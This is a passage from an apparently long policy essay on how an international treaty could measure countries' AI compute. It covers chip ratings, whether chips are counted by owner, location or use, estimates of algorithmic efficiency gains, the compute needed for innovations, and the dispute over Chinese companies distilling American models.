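Ratings also depend on who publishes them. According to Li and colleagues, China's official statistics convert hardware into theoretical peak speed on 32-bit numbers. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 on that basis, where one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. An H100 does 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, about a fifteenth of its speed at 16 bits. The target therefore equals 4.5 million H100s when read as a 32-bit figure, but only about 300,000 when read as a 16-bit figure.

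A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. The quoted figure didn't specify a precision. It would be equivalent to 1.6 million H100s at 16 bits or 0.8 million at 8 bits. At 32 bits it would be 24 million, more than the world's stock, so the official was presumably using a shorter format. A treaty could remove this ambiguity by fixing one precision for everyone.

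It would be harder to settle how well the chips perform in practice. By rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing power, but Epoch AI cautions that the ratings may not match real performance. The ratings also vary, with You et al. finding published 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. They found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C and assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in China. If those chips delivered half the performance of Nvidia chips with the same rating, China's total would fall by 350,000 H100-equivalents.

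Li and colleagues compared ratings based on data sheets with ratings calibrated on real use. The two differed by about 10% for the H200, 31% for the 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a company that is promoting its own unit and has tested it on ten servers at one site. Still, corrections that large could change a country's share.

Several other things determine what a chip delivers:

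- **Power.** Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 needed about 1.1 kilowatts. With equal shares in H100-equivalents, a country that relied on Huawei would need about twice as much electricity.
- **Networking.** Li and colleagues measured efficiencies of 87% to 93% when just eight H100s in one server exchanged results, and large training runs use thousands of chips.
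- **Software and staff.** Unreliable software holds back Chinese chips. With smuggled Nvidia chips the problem is repairs, because Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can.

A treaty could include correction factors for all this, but the parties would have strong incentives to dispute them. Under a cap, a government would want a low rating for its own chips so that it could install more of them. China might report large totals at home but argue in the negotiations that its chips deliver far less than their specifications. The Americans could reply that better software would soon close the gap, and that China would then have more chips than its share should allow.

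### Which chips belong to China?

Even with an agreed rating, estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%. Much of the difference comes from what people count as Chinese.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but not smuggled chips or compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead uses customs records to calculate where compute is located. It reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk counts all the compute Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad, and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which it compares with a world total of about 20 million.

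ChinaTalk's figures can be added up for each definition:

| What counts as Chinese | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China or legally imported | 1.36 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Switching from the first definition to the last doubles China's share, although no chips move. Rented capacity adds the most, just over a million H100-equivalents, and is also the least certain part. ChinaTalk puts it between 600,000 and 1.8 million, and the total between 1.8 and 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

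The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain too. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At OpenAI's figure of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

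The American share is high on any definition. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. The American lead over China is about 7 to 1 by Epoch AI's location figures and at least 13 to 1 by its ownership figures. The ownership ratio is higher partly because that count omits smuggled chips. If a treaty capped every country's holdings at the same level, leaving out rented chips would benefit China, and including them would benefit the United States.

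ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes too long to travel. One of its readers replied that restrictions on sending Chinese data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument seems better. Distance would slow a training run split between China and Malaysia, but a developer could run the whole job in Malaysia and send home only the finished model.

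### Countries that host other people's chips

The choice of definition matters most to countries such as Malaysia, whose data centres serve customers elsewhere. CSIS, using projections from early 2025, expected Malaysia's data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. It expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that. If half of the leased capacity powered AI chips as efficient as OpenAI's, those chips would amount to about 290,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the quota the Diffusion Rule gave to all of Malaysia.

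If a treaty counted chips by location, ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would come out of Malaysia's share and could leave none for Malaysian developers. Malaysia would receive rent, taxes and some jobs. Its government would also have a kind of control that the owner and the tenant lack, because it could cut off the power or seize the hardware. Location is the simplest of the three definitions to apply, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Under this definition, a host government could ration its share by charging foreign tenants for it.

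If the treaty counted chips by owner, Malaysia could host as many foreign chips as it liked, but it would be difficult to establish who owned them. Grunewald describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said most of the directors were based in China. Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia would count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use.

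Counting by use would put Megaspeed's rentals in China's share, which is probably where they belong. It also fits the American developers better, since Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But tenants can change from month to month, and hosts would have to report their customers. The treaty would also have to define a user. OpenAI's inference for around a billion people worldwide would all count as American if the user is the developer, but much of it would count as Indian, Brazilian or German if the user is the person asking the question. Under the second definition, a country with no data centres could exhaust its budget through ChatGPT use alone.

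A treaty would have to use the same definition for every country. If Malaysia counted by location and the United States by ownership, an American company's chips in Malaysia would count twice, while a Malaysian company's chips in the United States would not count.

The United States recently combined tests of use, location and ownership in one rule. BIS issued it in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting around its chip controls by renting computing power. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule tests use by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. It tests location by requiring licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also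 exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, which is close to a test of ownership.

The harm to the host countries appeared within weeks. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. They add that banks have put loans for related projects on hold, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

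## Can effective compute be measured as one number?

A budget in effective compute would allow a country with more efficient methods fewer real operations than a country with less efficient ones, so the parties would need a figure for the efficiency of each country's methods. Inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP, but they cannot observe an efficiency gain because it compares a training run that took place with one that nobody carried out.

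### Constant and changing gains

The figure they would need is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it for two training algorithms, where "algorithm" means everything except the amount of compute: the design of the model, the training procedure, the balance between parameters and data, and so on. If the older algorithm reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, the newer one reaches the same level with

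**C ÷ f(C) FLOP**

where f(C) is the gain. If the gain is 4 at every scale, a country's effective compute is four times its physical compute, however it uses its chips.

If the gain changes with scale, each run needs its own multiplier, and the parties have to know the whole function. They also have to know which compute a published gain refers to. In the definition above, f depends on the older algorithm's compute, which is the quantity an inspector wants to find. Other figures give the gain at the newer algorithm's compute. Both conventions work, but confusing them can cause a large error.

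The gain may not be a finite number. Some algorithms stop improving however much compute they get, so a new model may be better than anything the old algorithm could produce, which would make the new model's effective compute infinite.

### Estimates of yearly growth

Most of the research asks how fast the gain grows for the field as a whole. The estimate that other work usually starts from comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of the errors a model makes in predicting text. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters and training data. Ho and colleagues took a standard formula for this and multiplied both quantities by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a billion parameters in 2023 do the work of a larger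 number in the reference year. The usual formula for training FLOP then gives:

**Effective compute = 6 × effective parameters × effective data**

On this measure, better methods doubled the effective compute from a fixed number of FLOP every 8.4 months, which means it grew by a factor of a little under three each year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its combined capability scale instead of loss. It assumes that capability equals k × log(FLOP) + b, where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The yearly gain from better methods is then exp(yearly rise in b ÷ k). Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives a gain of about 6×. The gain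 is 4× using k from Llama 2 alone and 20× using k from Llama 3.1 alone.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. For each capability level that some model has already reached, the post finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each later date, then fits a line to the decline in compute. The median across capability levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is 60×. The individual results run from 2× to about 30,000×, and three of the lines cover less than two months of 2025. One reader objected that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. Scher, who wrote the post, replied that he wasn't confident in the exact number either, but that even the low results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed.

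Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year comes from a 2026 review of these and other estimates, and covers all training, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, recalculated with newer data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
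| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ranges this wide lead to very different estimates of a country's share of effective compute. Suppose two countries use the same amount of FLOP, but one has methods a year behind the other's. If methods improve 2× a year, the leading country has 67% of their combined effective compute. At 10× a year it has 91%, and at 50× it has 98%.

### Why the estimates disagree

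Effective compute is hard to measure as one number partly because few models have both a known training compute figure and a benchmark score that researchers can compare over a long period. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI distinguishes catching up with existing models from progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier to measure because real models exist at both ends of the comparison. It is also probably faster, because a developer can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain is more than thirtyfold, but it depended on having the larger model to learn from. A country that relied on distillation would have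 high effective compute by this measure but couldn't go beyond what others had done.

Post-training gains are also hard to measure. In estimates collected by Epoch AI, individual techniques such as prompting a model to reason in steps often bring gains of 5× to 30×. Early reasoning models brought gains of about 10× on some tests of science and mathematics. Part of that gain comes from extra inference, which a count of training compute leaves out. Nobody has a reliable growth rate for post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

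The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, because the quality of methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be literally true and that the error need not average out. Developers choose how much data to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, the estimates will understate the contribution of data and overstate that of the passage of time.

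There is some sign of this. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate of efficiency by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole of a threefold yearly gain, the gain would be only about 13% a year. But he warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could even go the other way if the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms. Epoch AI's reviewer, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating.

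The assumption that the gain depends only on the date causes a more basic problem for a treaty, because it gives every country the same multiplier in the same year. Each country's share of effective compute then equals its share of FLOP. Even an accurate growth rate for the whole field therefore doesn't help the parties divide a budget. They would need a separate estimate of the gain for each country, and none of these studies provides one.

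### Better data or better algorithms

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data brought a 12.0× gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe brought a 3.7× gain over the oldest.

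Multiplied together, those gains would make 44×, but the gain measured jointly was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show some of the benefits of newer recipes, many of which are meant to keep very large runs from failing. Careful data filtering, however, may matter less for large models.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical about algorithms. Leaving aside the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and one correction to how developers sized their models, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×. By his own account he isn't an expert on training these models. But his sanity check is useful for anyone choosing a unit. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a program called nanochat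 now matches it for $73, a fall of about 600×. Byrnes suggests it might break down like this:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 2.5× from running the hardware better
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 8× from better data

Only the last two, 40× between them, would belong in effective compute. Cheaper hardware changes how much compute a dollar buys. Running it better raises utilisation, which an inspector already counts by measuring actual FLOP. A developer's utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, and its engineers might then restore it to 60%. The developer might call that a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but a treaty that accepted the claim would count the same improvement twice.

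### What small experiments showed about scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations responsible by running ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

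The individual gains were small. A newer activation function, which transforms signals inside the network, gave 1.17×. A newer way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44×, and a better optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps signals within a stable range. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made almost no difference.

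The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching to the Transformer, gives a combined gain of 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. A treaty body that multiplied the gains from a list of known techniques would make the same mistake, and would credit a country with almost three times its actual gain. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× of the 22,000×, even with generous allowances for better data and other things they did not test.

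So they tested whether gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the type of network that was standard for language before the Transformer arrived in 2017. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they fitted these curves:

**Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093**

**LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067**

Ten times as much compute cuts the remaining loss by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. This difference compounds, so the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, the original version of the paper put the gain at 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A later revision puts these gains at 7.9× and 29×, and extrapolates to about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, Transformers with and without the improvements made after 2017 had nearly the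 same exponent, so the value of those improvements hardly depended on scale.

The other scale-dependent change was the correction to how developers sized their models. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised them to spend most of their extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas to calculate the gain from this correction, instead of training new models. The gain is small at low compute and reaches 3.7× at the 2023 level of compute.

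Extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, all the changes studied in the paper combine to a gain of 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 1,309, or about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, which is the basis for the paper's claim that they account for 88% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and the gap might come from data, from innovations outside the study, or from errors in the exponents.

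Those errors could be large. The LSTM runs stopped near 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the curve by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total then ranged from 485× to almost 36,000×. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. But in every variant Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

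The list of such changes may also be too short. The paper credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a constant gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

Forethought also shows that the yearly rate of efficiency gains depends on scale. By the original version's figures, efficiency at the compute frontier rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. For runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. A country limited to small runs would have seen much slower progress from the same published ideas. A treaty that capped the size of runs would therefore probably slow the growth of effective compute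 as well as physical compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They used published results to estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer, in line with the later experiments, and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, several times the figure Gundlach and colleagues used.

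They also trained small models at two sizes, with about 50 and 110 million parameters:

| Change to the model | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues expected the first two to depend on compute, and both went from harmful to roughly neutral as compute increased. But the ones expected to be independent of compute also depended on it, in the opposite direction, and the combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size. This is weak evidence about the frontier, because the study tested only two sizes and stopped training well before the models had finished improving, but it suggests that gains usually change with compute.

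Two of these techniques also have benefits that a training gain doesn't measure. FlashAttention barely changes the number of FLOP but has cut training time by up to a third. Multi-query attention saves nothing in training, but its inventor reported that it made text generation about twelve times faster.

### How the reference changes the shares

Suppose two countries train with the same modern method, and one uses 100 times as many FLOP as the other. Measured against that method, the gain is 1 for both, so the country using more FLOP has 100 times as much effective compute.

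Measured against the LSTM, the gain rose from 6.3× to 26× as compute rose thirtyfold. If the gain follows a power law, the exponent is log(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ log(30), or about 0.417. The larger country's gain is then about 6.8 times the smaller one's (100^0.417), and its effective compute is about 680 times as large. Changing the baseline alone therefore cuts the smaller country's share of their total from 1% to about 0.15%.

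This calculation is only an illustration, with invented countries and an exponent from two data points. It also assumes that the published gains are measured at the newer method's compute. The revised curves support this, since they show the Transformer reaching the relevant levels of loss near 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the gains were measured at the older method's compute, the ratio would be about 2,700 (100 raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.583). The exponents of the revised curves give a ratio of about 600, which would fall to about 340 if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller and rise to about 1,200 if it were 25% larger.

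The effect is weaker but still substantial at less extreme ratios. The United States leads China by about 7 to 1 when chips are counted by location. That lead would become roughly 16 to 1 if each country used all its chips for one training run with the same method.

Few countries would do that, which creates another difficulty. Ten runs of 10^24 physical FLOP add up to 10^25, but if the gain grows with scale, their combined effective FLOP would be lower than that of a single 10^25 run. With an exponent of 0.42, a country that split its FLOP into ten equal runs would get only 38% of the effective compute of one large run. An annual national total would therefore depend on how each country organised its work, and a country could fit more physical FLOP into its budget by doing many medium-sized runs.

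The reference also affects how fast a budget appears to run out. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays flat against ordinary Transformers, where the paper assumes a constant 2× gain. With LSTMs as the reference, a country that only bought more chips would appear to improve its methods every year.

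The choice of reference algorithm doesn't matter if each country may train a single model and the shares are equal. Both models must then perform equally well on the chosen test, because any reference algorithm would need the same compute to match either of them. The choice does matter when the shares are unequal. If two countries with the same method agree to divide effective compute two to one, the larger share is 67% of the physical FLOP with the modern reference and 62% with the LSTM. The country with the larger share would therefore want the modern reference, and the other would want the LSTM.

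The parties would also need to agree on a scale to use one fixed multiplier. Suppose two countries have equal FLOP, but one uses Transformers and the other uses LSTMs. A comparison at 10^15 FLOP would give the first country 86% of their combined effective compute, and a comparison at 3 × 10^16 FLOP would give it 96%. Both scales are tiny by current standards, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM at 10^25 FLOP to find the right figure there. A recent published recipe that inspectors could train at several sizes would be a more practical reference, though they would still have to extrapolate to the largest runs.

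Finally, the gain depends on the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall capability score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Anthropic's effective compute for the same FLOP would therefore be higher if measured with a coding test and lower if measured with an image test.

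The choice of test can make newer data look worse than older data. Patel and Han found that models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Their test consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in English, and training on patents helps little with those. Models that a country trained mainly on text in its own language would probably also score badly on such a test. The country would benefit from this under a budget set in effective compute, because its methods would look inefficient and it could use more physical FLOP for the same allowance.

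## Who makes the efficiency gains, and how fast do they spread?

Countries' shares of effective compute differ from their shares of FLOP mainly while some countries have more efficient methods than others. A budget in effective compute therefore makes most sense if laboratories in rich countries produce the efficiency gains and keep them to themselves. Most of the known gains did come from rich countries, but the published ones have spread to other countries.

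### What it takes to develop an innovation

Peter Barnett of MIRI, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they built on. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where he could find it. The table shows eight of the 36, with speeds converted into the equivalent number of H100s.

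| Innovation | Purpose | Country and year | FLOP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | UK, 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | US, 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters | Germany, 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tracks word order | China, 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1 |
| PTD-P | Spreads training over many chips | US, 2021 | Negligible | 485 |
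| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance parameters and data | UK and US, 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Not known |
| Pipeline parallelism | Keeps chips busy during training | Singapore, 2023 | Negligible | 5 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory | China, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not known |

American teams produced or shared in 24 of the 36, and Chinese teams produced six. The other six came from Britain (three), Canada, Singapore and Germany. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia appears. The sample covers only the models of one American and one Chinese company, but it is some of the only evidence on other countries. It also shows that a small country can contribute with very little hardware. AdamW took less than an H100's worth of chips, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it.

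That is getting harder. Without the nine innovations that used a negligible number of operations, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware needs grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The computing speed a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the hardware behind a typical innovation must have grown about 60% a year.

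Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The choice of unit matters because the two caps would block different work. PTD-P does the same mathematics as older methods but spreads it over more chips, so testing it takes only a few training steps but requires hundreds of chips. A FLOP cap would allow this test, but an eight-chip cap would not. A FLOP cap at GPT-2's level would forbid the experiments for multi-head latent attention, while an eight-chip cap would only delay them. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 45 days on 100 H100s and a year and a half on eight.

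The result for chips is less certain than the one for FLOP. Only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure, and 13 of those fall clearly below eight H100s. Of the 13 without a figure, ten used more than 10^22 FLOP. The estimate that eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations therefore leaves out most of the experiments that used the most compute.

Barnett lists several other limits. He could count only the experiments that papers reported, so he missed failed attempts, early exploration and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up at scale. He left out post-training and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed for their own models. Developers also tend to cite themselves, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, so he thinks the table probably overstates China's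 contribution. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would economise, and many could have managed with less compute than they used.

If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. CSIS's estimate for the Diffusion Rule implies a price of about $25,000 per chip, so the hardware would cost about $25 million, and it would run for a month. Many governments could pay for that, but few university departments could.

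### Do the biggest gains need the most compute?

Counting innovations gives a small improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, weighs them by their gains instead and reaches a conclusion less favorable to countries with few chips. He worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues that divided innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent innovations, almost all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives. He thinks such innovations take large amounts of compute to develop and validate, so export controls will slow progress by making them harder to discover.

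Barnett's figures for the Transformer don't fit this well. Its developers used one machine with eight chips from 2016, and a single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all the experiments in the paper in about 28 hours. The invention itself took little compute, although the gain from the Transformer grows with scale, which favours large users. Josephson's argument works better for validation. His example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique whose benefits were not apparent when researchers tried it on small models in 2019.

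Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers carry out frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, and Barnett's growth rates support this reply. A country with a few hundred chips can probably still take part in this research, but one with eight is increasingly limited to using what others find.

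### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, the export-compliant version of the H100. According to Josephson, the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's final run for Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many.

The two chips are almost equally fast at arithmetic, so the hours are roughly comparable. At peak speed, Meta's chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The run needed 3.8 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek's run comes to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The real figure could be higher, because DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which these chips can do up to twice as fast.

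Josephson credits multi-head latent attention, a mixture-of-experts design and mixed-precision training. V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama, but uses only some of them for each token.

The chip-hours exclude research. The reported experiments for DeepSeek's own five innovations used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or a sixth of the final run's compute by the estimate above, and failed experiments would add to that. Even so, the whole effort was small by American standards. A cluster of 2,000 H800s could have completed the final run in 58 days.

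Chip limits may have caused DeepSeek's efficiency. Barnett thinks it plausible that scarcity would push researchers towards methods that use less compute, while Josephson sees DeepSeek as evidence that good methods still need scale to work. One company's history isn't enough to test either view, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times the chips. It does show that hardware controls did not keep a Chinese developer from being among the most efficient in the world.

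### Papers, open models and people

Eleven of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from outside China, some of them from Britain, Germany and Singapore. When V3 came out in December 2024, those eleven had been public for a median of about two and a half years, although DeepSeek may have adopted some of them in earlier models. The newest, a method for training a model to predict several tokens at once, came from an American and French team in April 2024. DeepSeek published its own version eight months later.

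Methods also spread from China to the United States. A Chinese company introduced rotary position encoding in 2021, and Meta used it in Llama 3. Under a budget in effective compute, this Chinese research would raise an American developer's multiplier.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, spread gains by letting other developers build on them directly and study their design. The parameters don't reveal the training data or failed experiments, so a written account of the training also helps. Meta and DeepSeek both provided extensive details, which is one reason Barnett chose their models.

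Engineers who move from one laboratory to another can bring knowledge that companies leave out of their papers, such as which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which ones to skip. There is little public data on how much this contributes to the spread of efficiency gains, and a treaty body would have trouble tracking it.

### The dispute over distillation

The most contested route is distillation, because it lets a developer learn from a model whose owner has published neither the parameters nor the methods. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept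 that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but they object to the scale and to the methods of access, which they say violated the American companies' terms of use.

By their account, the Chinese companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and when a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. Some requests were designed to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning. The advisory says DeepSeek used such material for both V3 and R1, and it describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

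Chinese state media explain the companies' progress differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) linked the shrinking gap with American models to advances by DeepSeek that more Chinese developers are now matching.

Both accounts can be partly true. V3 rested on published research and DeepSeek's own innovations, whatever distillation added. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because the volume of extracted data is a poor guide to its value. Generating ten billion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3 405B would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used to pre-train that model. A small amount of text can pass on part of what a very large training run produced, and neither a FLOP budget nor a chip budget would capture the transfer.

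If American companies now manage to block most of this access, the next few generations of Chinese models will be a test of the US government's account. A widening gap would support it, although tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

### Methods that stay secret

Barnett's catalogue includes only innovations that became public, so it can't show how many gains laboratories keep secret.

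There are signs that the stock of secret efficiency gains is large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Josephson quotes, has written that every frontier company regularly finds compute-equivalent gains, many of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and occasionally one of about 10×. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data but then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is good evidence that other developers don't yet have these details and could use them.

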